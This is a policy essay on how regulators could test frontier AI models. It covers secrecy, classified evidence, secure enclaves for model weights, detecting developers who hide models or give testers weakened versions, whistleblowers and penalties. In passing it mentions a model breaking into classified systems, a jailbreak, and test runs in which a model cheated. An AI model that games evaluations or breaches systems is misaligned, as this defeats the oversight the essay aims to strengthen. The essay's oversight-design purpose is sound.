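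Trade secrets are hardest to protect when staff leave, because testers remember the training methods they learned about. EU officials must declare new jobs for two years after they leave, and their institution can forbid a job that conflicts with its interests. An American agency could pay departing testers not to work for AI developers for a year, by which time much of what they knew would be out of date. If six testers left each year and each received $300,000, this would cost $1.8 million a year. The restriction might also discourage scarce specialists from taking the job, which is a harder problem than the cost.

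### Keeping secrecy from hiding a bad finding

Secrecy can protect an agency as much as a company. If the public sees only that Model X "does not meet the threshold", outsiders cannot tell whether the agency tested it properly, gave in to pressure, or made an arithmetic mistake. The Supreme Court observed in *Monsanto* that public disclosure can be an effective check on the EPA's decisions.

Companies also claim trade secret protection too often. By December 2023, drug makers had made more than 10,500 trade secret claims in their reports to Oregon, according to figures the industry cited in court. The state had never published any of the information. Some of those claims were surely valid, but a system that accepts every claim gives companies no reason to make fewer. AI developers would have the same incentive, and the information they withhold can directly affect a regulator's findings.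 MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that AI researchers and two organizations warned, in a brief on the xAI case, that undisclosed training data can conceal contaminated benchmarks. A model trained on the test questions will score higher than its ability justifies.

American chemicals law offers a partial remedy. Since 2016, companies have had to justify most confidentiality claims when they make them, and the EPA must review at least a quarter of most kinds of claim. Protection usually expires after ten years unless the company renews it. That is far too long for AI, where one year might be enough for test questions and results. The AI regulator should also write the redactions itself after hearing from the developer. This would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act, which has developers make and justify their own redactions.

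A finding could then have a public part and a confidential annex. Suppose the law says that a model can automate AI research if it completes at least half of a representative set of research tasks without human help. After a 45-day test, the public part might read:

> The agency finds that Model X can automate AI research. Company A trained the model with about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has used it internally for four months. The agency tested the version that did the most work inside the company, with its safeguards off and with Company A's best prompts and tools. Outside researchers chose ten tasks. Model X succeeded in 127 of 220 attempts, and in at least half of its attempts on six of the ten tasks. A search of the training data found none of the test questions. Company records support the result: Model X wrote 41 of 50 sampled changes to the training code. Outside experts examined ten changes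 and judged seven of them substantial. Company A disputes the finding, arguing that the tasks were shorter than real research projects and that its staff still decide which projects to pursue. The agency has withheld two training methods, the data mixture, and the wording of four tasks, all of which are in the confidential annex. An independent reviewer has read the annex and agrees that this summary is not misleading.

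Competitors would learn from a published finding how capable Model X is, but not how to build it. Even the capability result is unreleased information with some commercial value, and no agency could publish a finding without revealing it. The statute should therefore say from the start that findings will be public, so that Company A could not later claim it expected them to stay confidential.

Publishing the numbers also lets outsiders raise objections that they could not raise if the agency published only its conclusion. A statistician might point out that the 220 attempts cover only ten tasks. If Model X could reliably do exactly half of all AI research tasks, there would still be about a 38% chance that it could do six or more of a random sample of ten. The agency would have to answer that objection, perhaps by testing more tasks.

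## Handling classified information and model weights

A test of Model X can involve the government's secrets as well as Company A's. A question about making a nerve agent may itself be classified, and so may a list of weaknesses in military networks. In June 2026, an official confirmed that one of Anthropic's models had found flaws in classified US systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Senator Warner had told a hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, the model broke into almost all of them "not in weeks but in hours". The model is a private company's product, but the record of that test is presumably highly classified.

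### What the US government can classify

The rules come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An authorized official can classify information only if all of these conditions hold:

- The US government owns the information, controls it, produced it, or had somebody produce it.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, such as weapons, intelligence, technology relating to national security, or the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure.
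- Disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and the official can identify or describe the damage.

The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, still applies the order and issued new appeal procedures under it on 17 August (ISOO 2026).

The first condition leaves most of Company A's work outside the classification system. Its training code may matter a great deal to national security, but Company A wrote and owns it, and officials can't classify it just because they consider it dangerous. They can classify the questions the NSA writes for Model X, the transcripts of an NSA test, the report on the results, and work that a company does for the government. In May, OpenAI, Google and six other companies agreed to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve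 Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

A copy of Model X's weights in a government vault is a harder case, because the order doesn't define "control". An official could argue that the government controls whatever it holds. Company A would reply that it lent the copy for a test and never gave up the right to decide who uses the model. Congress could settle this in advance by stating in law that submitting a model for testing doesn't give the government control of it for classification purposes.

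The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, or when they significantly doubt the need for secrecy. But it gives companies no right to sue when officials break these rules, and officials tend to classify too much. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, they made 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, which carry an existing classification into a new document, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. One classified question could therefore lead officials to classify a whole report on Model X. The order tells them to put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum "whenever practicable", and an AI statute could make that mandatory.

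### Private work that the law can make secret

Two older statutes can impose secrecy on work that the government neither paid for nor controls.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition of this "Restricted Data" doesn't depend on who produced it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it.

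The government tested the born-secret rule in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from interviews, visits to weapons plants and unclassified publications, and *The Progressive* magazine planned to print his article. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication, fearing that wrongly allowing it could help spread nuclear weapons. Six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case and the article appeared. No higher court ruled on whether the rule is constitutional.

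The rule could apply to Model X during an ordinary safety test. If a tester asked for a nuclear weapon design and the model produced a correct one, the transcript would probably become Restricted Data immediately, even on a private server. Company A would then have a log that most of its employees couldn't lawfully read. The company would do better to leave such tests to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. The agency has worked with Anthropic on nuclear risks since 2024. No comparable law covers biological weapons or AI research, so a body that tests only whether Model X can automate AI research should rarely have this problem.

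Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency concludes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year and the agency can renew it. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. Inventors can claim compensation, but those who disclose the invention risk two years in prison.

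In 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received a secrecy order after applying for a patent on a cipher device. The government withdrew it after protests. Company A could avoid these orders by never seeking patents on its training methods, which it would rather keep as trade secrets.

The government therefore has no general power to classify a private AI model. Export controls can limit who receives one, as Anthropic found in June, but they don't classify it.

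### Cleared testers and uncleared engineers

Anyone who sees classified information must have a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement, and a need to know the information for their work. In 2025, a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average. If the agency hired a tester on the day Company A's staff began using Model X, she would probably receive her clearance around day 240, four months after the launch. Some people get interim clearances sooner. The US rarely gives non-citizens access to classified information, which excludes many AI researchers.

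The agency can avoid much of this by keeping most of its tests unclassified. Running a machine-learning experiment doesn't require government secrets, so a team studying automated research could work without clearances and bring in two or three cleared colleagues for tasks involving weapons or hacking. The American AI Security Act makes this harder by giving the tests to the NSA, where nearly everybody needs a clearance.

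Classified tests also make a model harder to fix. Suppose the NSA tells Company A that Model X failed a hacking test but can't say which task it failed. The engineers can't reproduce the failure, so they might train the model to refuse far more than necessary or fix the wrong weakness.

According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), Amazon found the jailbreak behind the June directive. Anthropic called it "simple" and said that other public models had similar weaknesses. If the evidence had been classified, Anthropic might not have known enough to make that argument to the government.

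The agency could write an unclassified task that exposes the same weakness, or arrange security clearances for a few of Company A's engineers before testing starts. In an emergency that threatens lives or the homeland, the executive order lets an agency head tell people without clearances what they need to know. This exception would help if Model X were attacking a hospital, but not with routine repairs.

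A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends some secrecy because early testing gives the government a head start on offensive and defensive hacking, which it would want to keep private. That is a good reason to classify what the NSA learns about its own targets, but not to classify every test. An agency that only wants to keep its test questions out of training data can keep them confidential without classifying them, so the testers and Company A's lawyers don't need clearances.

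### Defending against evidence that the company can't see

A company that loses a model because of a government finding will want to see the evidence. The leading American case on classified evidence is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects in 2012, but neither CFIUS nor the president showed Ralls the evidence.

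A federal appeals court held that this denied Ralls due process. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision itself, but the judges could review the procedure. At a minimum, the government had to:

- tell the company about the action;
- give it the unclassified evidence behind the decision;
- let it rebut that evidence.

The court didn't require the government to disclose classified evidence. If a finding about Model X relied on 220 unclassified attempts at research tasks and one classified hacking test, Company A would receive the results of the 220 attempts. If the finding relied mainly on the classified test, Company A might receive little more than a notice.

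The Ninth Circuit required more in *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012). The Treasury Department had frozen the assets of an Oregon charity, partly on classified evidence. The judges held that the department should have reduced the disadvantage to the charity where it could, for example by providing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a clearance see the evidence. They still upheld the freeze because they thought these steps wouldn't have changed the result. Giving a cleared lawyer access to the evidence is only a partial remedy, because the government decides who gets clearance, courts seldom overrule a refusal, and the lawyer can't tell the client what the evidence contains.

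Federal judges can read classified evidence privately without a clearance. But if no one challenges a test report, the judge may not notice that the testers counted a run in which the model cheated as a success, or that they tested an old checkpoint. Courts sometimes avoid this problem by deciding cases without the secret evidence. In January 2025, the Supreme Court relied only on the public record when it upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns".

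The EU's highest court took a firmer position in *Kadi* (2013), a case about a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen. If the authorities won't show evidence to the judges, the judges must decide the case on the remaining evidence. They can accept a summary in place of secret material, but they weigh how much the secrecy has hurt the person's defence.

Congress could borrow from both approaches by requiring that the unclassified evidence be enough on its own to support any final finding. Classified results could still prompt further tests or justify a short emergency order. The requirement would also make it easier to comply with the FRONTIER Act, under which the Commerce Secretary must show a company all the information behind a suspension. That would be hard to do if the information were classified.

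### Where the weights stay during a test

A tester can't send a classified question to Company A's ordinary servers. Company A has to either build a system that the government approves for classified work or give the government a copy of Model X's weights. The second option creates another copy that could be stolen, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without safeguards.

A 2024 report by RAND, an American research organization, is still the usual reference on securing model weights. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer at each level should be able to stop.

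| Security level | Attacker it should stop | RAND's example of the attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
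| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND thought reaching level 5 would take years and require help from the national security agencies. It also recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few tightly controlled systems.

An agency could test Model X in three places:

| Place | Who can copy the weights | What it allows | Main weakness |
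|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's servers | Company A | Any test the interface supports, but usually no classified questions | Company A can watch the prompts, and the testers have to trust that it loaded the right version |
| Government facility | Company A and the agency | Every kind of test, including classified ones | The agency must protect another copy and run a very large model by itself |
| Jointly controlled enclave | Neither side, from inside the enclave | Most kinds of test, including classified ones if the government approves the system | It is complicated to build and relies partly on security features in the chips |

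A government facility with no internet connection could be harder to steal from than Company A's servers, which have to stay online to serve customers. A facility that handles classified questions must also meet the security rules of a committee led by the head of the NSA, which Trump re-established on 12 June (Hernandez, 2026, *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems*). But Mythos had reportedly broken into classified systems within hours, so classified status alone doesn't prove that a system is secure.

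A joint enclave could work like this:

1. Company A puts an encrypted copy of the weights on isolated servers, on its own premises or at a site both sides accept.
2. The chips produce a signed record of the software they have loaded, and both sides compare it with the version they approved.
3. Company A releases the decryption key only to those chips. The testers' prompts also arrive encrypted, so Company A can't read them.
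4. Results leave through a gateway that both sides control.
5. After the test, both sides watch as staff wipe the servers and destroy the key.

The gateway can limit how fast data leaves. Ten copies of Model X writing 50 tokens a second each would produce about 2 kilobytes of text a second, so a limit of 10 kilobytes a second wouldn't slow the testers down. If the model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief would need more than three years to copy them out at that rate.

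Deeper access makes the limit harder to keep. If the activations of one layer take 20 kilobytes per token, the same ten copies produce 10 megabytes a second. If the gateway allowed that rate, the weights could be copied out in 28 hours. The testers should therefore analyse activations inside the enclave and export only their results.

The chips' security features aren't enough on their own. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to the machines and less than $1,000 of equipment extracted secret keys from several makers' secure processors. The enclave would still need guards, cameras and a rule that nobody enters alone.

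### Whether compulsory access makes theft more likely

Developers can reasonably object that a government holding every company's best models would be an ideal target for theft. Several bills would put the NSA in charge of testing, and in 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from that agency. North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

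The risk a copy adds depends heavily on how long the government keeps it. If thieves have a 2% chance per year of stealing the weights from a government facility, a 45-day test adds a risk of about 0.25%. Keeping the copy for five years in case somebody disputes the result raises the risk to almost 10%. It would be safer for the agency to record the fingerprint of the weights, delete its copy and require Company A to preserve the same version.

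If one facility holds models from six companies, a single break-in could expose all six. Separate enclaves would limit the damage but would cost more and need more staff.

The objection is much stronger against Warner's earlier bill, which would give the weights to the NSA, than against the EU's power to request access through an API. Testing on Company A's servers creates no new copy of the weights, but it adds user accounts that an attacker could hijack. The company can reduce that risk by making the accounts expire and giving each tester only the access a test requires. RUSI recommends both measures for government access generally, and asks whether the 30 days in the June order are the minimum a review needs or only what could be negotiated.

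Compulsory access might also reduce the risk of theft from the company. If an inspector finds that 37 people can copy Model X's weights, or that nobody answers the alarm for 25 minutes, Company A has a reason to fix problems that a foreign intelligence service could already be exploiting. If RAND is right that the highest security level requires government help, a developer that wants that help will have to show some officials how it protects the model.

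### When two governments give conflicting orders

Suppose the European Commission orders Company A to give the Commission's testers access to Model X, and the US Commerce Department then forbids access by any foreign national. Company A can't obey both, and its executives would almost certainly obey the Commerce Department. Refusing the Commission could cost the company $1.5 billion, but breaking American export law can lead to heavy fines and, for individuals who break it wilfully, up to 20 years in prison.

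Holding the test in California wouldn't solve the problem, because American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country.

In return for Commerce lifting its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of its current and future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, so a European test could still stop halfway through.

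China could put American regulators in the same position. Its commerce ministry has met technology companies to discuss possible export bans on their best models, according to Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*. China's Data Security Law already forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval.

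Courts offer limited relief when one country's law forbids a company from releasing information that another country demands. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the US Supreme Court held that a judge shouldn't have dismissed a Swiss company's lawsuit over its failure to produce bank records, because Swiss law forbade their release and the company had tried in good faith to get permission. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Court held that a foreign ban doesn't stop American judges from ordering a company to produce evidence. Company A could ask a European court to reduce its fine on grounds similar to those in *Rogers*, but the Commission still wouldn't have the test results.

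The United States and China spent years in a comparable dispute over auditing. American law required a regulator to inspect the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges, but China wouldn't allow inspections of audit firms there. In 2020, Congress threatened to ban trading in the affected companies' shares. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining audit files that year. A trading ban would have hurt both sides, since Chinese companies wanted American investors and American investors already owned their shares.

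The EU has some of the same leverage because American developers want European customers, but it would lose useful AI tools if it shut them out. An agreement could give foreign regulators a standing export licence for supervised tests in a joint enclave. It would also need to cover results, because American officials could share the results of a classified test with the Commission only under a statute, a presidential direction or other US rules on disclosure to foreign governments. The EU and the United States have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007, but it doesn't oblige either side to share any.

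## Detecting concealment and penalizing refusal

In 2017, General Electric (GE) asked the European Commission to approve its purchase of a wind turbine blade manufacturer. GE said it had no offshore turbine in development more powerful than its existing 6-megawatt model, but at the time it was offering customers a 12-megawatt one. The Commission learned this from a third party and fined GE €52 million in 2019, about four hours of the company's revenue.

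Company A could leave Model X off a list in the same way. It could also hand over a weaker version for testing, or answer every question so narrowly that the agency doesn't learn what it needs to know. To detect these tactics, an agency needs evidence that Company A doesn't control or can't change afterwards.

### Records that other companies keep

An agency can compare Company A's reports with the records of its chip supplier, its electricity company, its customers and any cloud provider it rents from.

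Suppose Company A leaves Model X out of its filings and reports the 40,000 accelerators that run it as idle. The electricity company's meter readings would contradict this, because the chips would draw 56 megawatts. A claim that the chips serve customers would be harder to disprove, but the agency could compare it with what customers paid for. If 38,000 accelerators handled the same traffic last quarter, Company A would have to explain why it now needs 78,000.

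Like the count of accelerator-hours, this check can miss a small model. Distilling Model X into a student with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 16 million accelerator-hours, or 5.5% of what the fleet provides in four months. Company A could probably hide that within the normal variation in customer demand. If it rented the chips instead, it would pay about $32 million, and the cloud provider would have a record of the bill. The agency would need to subpoena the provider, or have a law that makes providers report large customers.

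Chip records can also mislead. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped, so a regulator that counted licences would have overestimated how many chips the buyers had. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. That would help an agency find an undeclared data centre, but it would not show which model the chips were running.

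### Fingerprints, and the version that testers receive

The fingerprint that Company A files for Model X's weights on day 0 is a *cryptographic hash*. Nobody can work out the weights from it, so filing it doesn't reveal them. If the company later gives testers a weakened copy, that copy's fingerprint won't match the one on file.

A fingerprint mismatch proves only that two files differ. If Company A stores Model X's weights with less precision to save memory, the fingerprint changes completely although the model behaves almost as before. Each filing should therefore identify the earlier version the model came from and describe what changed. A model that Company A never filed has no fingerprint to compare, so this method depends on the cross-checks that reveal the model's existence.

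Hashes can also protect logs. At the end of each day, Company A could combine that day's security log with the previous day's hash, compute a new hash and send it to the agency. If the company went back a month later and deleted the alert from day 41, the hashes for day 41 and every later day would no longer match those the agency held. The agency would hold only a short string of characters per day and learn nothing else unless it asked for the log. Hashing wouldn't detect a false entry written on day 41 itself.

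Testers who reach Model X through an interface can't compute a fingerprint, but they can compare behaviour. In 2024, Stanford researchers compared the outputs of 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models with those of the weights Meta had published, and 11 services didn't match. An agency could compare the version it tests with the version engineers use in the same way. If their true success rates on a set of tasks were 60% and 35%, about 60 attempts with each would usually be enough to show the difference.

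A company can also make a product behave differently when a regulator tests it. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI developer could likewise recognise a tester's account and send its prompts to a more cautious model.

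EU rules make this harder. Article 92 of the AI Act left it unclear how deep a test could go. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, covers the model's weights, the computers that host it and every level of access that the provider's employees have. Testers may inspect and change the state of the system while the model runs. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would track the test, which would make it harder for Company A to recognise the testers or prepare for their next question. Without those logs, though, the Commission's own records would be the only account of what its testers did, so it should keep them carefully.

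### Required records and signatures

An agency can compare records only if the developer has kept them. A law could require Company A to keep the scheduler logs, the access logs, the evaluation results with their prompts, the agent transcripts, and a copy of every version that staff use for real work. Storage would not cost much. The 2.6 trillion tokens that 5,000 copies of Model X would write in four months take up about 10 terabytes. If one version of the weights takes up a terabyte and Company A saved a new one every day, the weights would take up another 120 terabytes over the same period. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing all 130 terabytes would cost about $2,600 a month.

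According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize, the reworked FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. An auditor would need records like these to meet those requirements.

A signature makes a particular person responsible for the answer. Since 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of every company listed in the United States have had to certify its financial reports. An executive who knowingly signs a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the violation is wilful. An AI law could require Company A's chief executive to certify that a filing lists every model above the threshold.

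An executive might sign the certificate in good faith and still be wrong, since a company can overlook a running checkpoint, as OpenAI did in July. A better certificate would describe how the company checked, for example by searching the scheduler on every cluster and asking the head of each research team. An executive could not honestly claim to have run a search that never happened.

### Employees who know

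Some deceptions leave no trace in any record an outsider would think to request. For example, an engineer may know that her team renamed a model the week before a filing was due.

Suppose that each person who knows about the omission has a 1% chance of reporting it within four months. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. If 500 people know, it is over 99%. When the chance per person is only 0.1%, the figures fall to 5% and 39%. Their decisions aren't independent, since colleagues who all think the omission is legal will all stay silent. Still, Company A would probably struggle to hide a model that most of its engineers use every day, and the chance of a report probably depends heavily on whether employees feel safe enough to speak.

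Employees have had reason to fear retaliation. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million in shares at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. They also report that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says her dismissal was unrelated to her objection. She denies the misconduct the company alleged, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

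**The European Union.** In late November 2025, the Commission's AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of general-purpose models. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members are among those who can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can attach documents and stay anonymous. Officials can ask follow-up questions through the tool's inbox without learning who the person is (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

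The whistleblower tool's anonymity matters because the AI Office's other channels don't offer it. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that the general complaints tool requires people to identify themselves and doesn't cover model providers' duties, while a separate channel serves companies that build on someone else's model. An engineer who knows about Model X would have to use the whistleblower tool.

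Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reports that protection against retaliation starts on 2 August 2026, later than the tool itself, under the EU's general whistleblower law. That law covers breaches of EU rules, so an engineer who reports Model X risks losing protection if lawyers later decide that the AI Act didn't yet apply to it. The law also offers little to an engineer in San Francisco, whose employer can dismiss her under American law.

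**California.** SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against certain employees who report a danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate. It also protects employees who report a breach of SB 53 itself, although Sayidali and colleagues criticise it for protecting only warnings about catastrophic risks. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an engineer who reported that a developer had used a summary to hide a dangerous Model X might qualify for protection.

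SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so the engineer who trained Model X may not qualify. It also wouldn't protect her for writing to the AI Office, because its list of recipients for protected reports leaves out foreign regulators. If she does qualify and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

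No federal statute protects AI company employees who warn about a danger that isn't yet illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover anyone who reasonably believes they are reporting a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The bipartisan House draft that would fund CAISI includes its own version of these protections.

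Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that Grassley's bill was still pending. He had tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September. The bill would also protect former employees and independent contractors, and would give them six years to file a claim.

It offers no money for information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. On a $1.5 billion fine, that would be at least $150 million, more than almost anyone's shares in Company A are worth. Rewards that large would also attract weak and invented claims, which the agency would have to sort through.

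### When withholding pays

A company that cares only about money will withhold a model if *G* > *p* × *F*, where *G* is the gain from withholding it, *p* is the chance of detection and *F* is the penalty.

Suppose Model X would add 10% to Company A's revenue of $137 million a day, and hiding the model lets the company skip a review that would delay the launch by 30 days. The company would then gain about $411 million in revenue by hiding it.

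| Penalty if caught | Cost to Company A | Chance of detection needed to make hiding unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for one violation, the most that SB 53 allows | 0.7% of a day's revenue | Even certain detection isn't enough |
| $1 million a day for the 120 days of internal use | $120 million, less than a day's revenue | Even certain detection isn't enough |
| 3% of yearly revenue, the EU's ceiling | $1.5 billion, about 11 days' revenue | 27% |
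| No sales of Model X for 90 days | About $1.2 billion | 33% |

If the chance of detection is 50%, the fine would have to be about $6.9 million a day over the 120 days to deter the company.

The last two rows look alike, but the penalties change differently as the model becomes more valuable. If Model X added 30% to revenue, the gain from hiding it would triple to $1.2 billion. The EU's fine would stay at $1.5 billion, so Company A would profit from hiding the model unless the chance of detection exceeded 82%. The cost of the 90-day ban would also triple, so the break-even chance of detection would still be 33%. A penalty on the product scales with the model's value, which matters because the models worth most to a company are probably the ones that regulators most need to see.

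If 50 employees know about Model X, whistleblower protection that raised each one's chance of reporting from 0.1% to 1% would raise the chance of detection from about 5% to 40%. In the original example, that is enough to make either the EU's maximum fine or the sales ban an effective deterrent.

Real companies don't decide by this calculation alone. Company A would also lose customers and government contracts if the public learned that it had lied, and its executives might be honest. But managers tend to be too confident that nobody will find out, and the penalty may come after they have left.

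### Penalties that fall on the product

The simplest penalty of this kind is a rule that nobody may sell a model until the agency has had its access. The Volkswagen case shows how well such a rule can work. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed its road test results on technical problems. Then the Environmental Protection Agency and California's regulator refused to approve its 2016 diesel cars until the company accounted for the results, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what the software did.

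Since 2012, US federal law has treated a drug as "adulterated" if the owner of the factory that made it delays, denies or limits an inspection. Selling an adulterated drug is illegal, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop the sale without showing that the drug itself is defective. The FDA can also enforce the rule against foreign factories by having their shipments stopped at the border.

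An AI statute could bar a developer from offering a model if the developer has delayed, denied or limited regulators' access to that model or to any model from which it was trained. The word "limited" would cover a developer that hands over a weaker version or allows testers only ten prompts an hour. As with inspections, a developer would need a quick review before the penalty applied.

A ban on sales doesn't threaten a company that never meant to sell the model. If Company A built Model X only to help design its successor, the law would have to suspend internal use, or block the company's next release until it gave the regulator access to Model X. Blocking the next release would be easier to enforce, since customers can see whether a product is on sale.

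Another option is an *adverse inference*, treating missing evidence as if it would have hurt the party that withheld it. In *Hammond Packing v. Arkansas* (1909), a meat company refused to produce documents and witnesses in a competition case. The Supreme Court let the state court reject the company's defence and enter judgment against it, because the refusal could fairly count as an admission that the defence had no merit. Similarly, if a foreign manufacturer won't supply its prices in a dispute over cheap imports, American trade officials may choose facts unfavourable to it from those available.

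The agency could presume that Model X can automate AI research until Company A lets testers in, because a company with an ordinary model could rebut the presumption in a few weeks by allowing the tests. The presumption could be false if the company refuses for other reasons, such as fear of exposing its training methods or an export order from its own government. Offering to run the tests in a jointly controlled enclave would remove some of those reasons.

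The same rule can apply when a company disputes whether the law covers it. In *Insurance Corp. of Ireland v. Compagnie des Bauxites* (1982), foreign insurers said a Pennsylvania court had no power over them, then ignored its orders to produce documents about their business there. The Supreme Court allowed the lower court to treat its jurisdiction as established. If Company A claimed that Model X fell below the compute threshold but refused to show its training logs, a statute could let the agency assume that the model exceeded the threshold.

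The agency should have to state whether a finding rests on tests or on a presumption triggered by a developer's refusal. If it announced that Model X was superintelligent because Company A had missed a deadline, other governments and investors might believe it, even though the agency had presumed the result rather than measured it.

### Article 101 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 101* page sets out when the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently in one of these ways:

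- breaking the Act's rules on such models;
- ignoring a request for documents or information, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- failing to take a measure that the Commission requested, such as reducing a risk;
- refusing access to a model for testing.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the percentage applies to the previous year, the maximum is a smaller share of a fast-growing company's current revenue. If Company A had taken in $25 billion last year and $50 billion this year, its maximum fine would be $750 million, less than six days of its current revenue.

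Before deciding on a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission must also consider proportionality, so the fine for a first offence might be far below the maximum. If Company A expected a fine of a tenth of the maximum, or $150 million, hiding Model X would be profitable even if the Commission were certain to find out.

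Because negligence is enough for a fine, a provider could be fined for an honest but careless list that left out a checkpoint. It isn't clear that the Commission can charge a provider for each day it refuses. The term "periodic penalty payment" appears in Article 101's rules for setting the amount, but the sentence that grants the power covers only fines.

The implementing regulation adds two tools that may matter more. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information, so Company A couldn't rely on a favourable result it got by testing a weaker model. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it must find, on first examination, that the provider has broken the Act and that there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest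 the Act protects. A refusal to let testers in would probably not meet that test by itself.

Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the data-protection company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance might hurt a company more than a single payment.

### What American agencies can fine, and what prosecutors can charge

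The US Constitution limits an agency's power to impose fines by itself. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in the kinds of lawsuits that common-law courts used to hear. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the SEC had used an in-house judge to order a hedge fund manager and his firm to pay $300,000 for fraud. The Supreme Court held that they had a right to a jury, because the civil penalty was meant to punish and the charge closely resembled common-law fraud.

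Two years later, the Court explained how an agency can still issue fines (Congressional Research Service, *FCC v. AT&T*, 2026). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined AT&T $57 million over its handling of customers' location data. On 4 June 2026, the Court upheld the procedure by eight votes to one, because the FCC's order doesn't bind anyone. A company can ignore the order and owes nothing until the Justice Department sues and proves the whole case from scratch to a jury. In the meantime, the company pays no interest, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against it.

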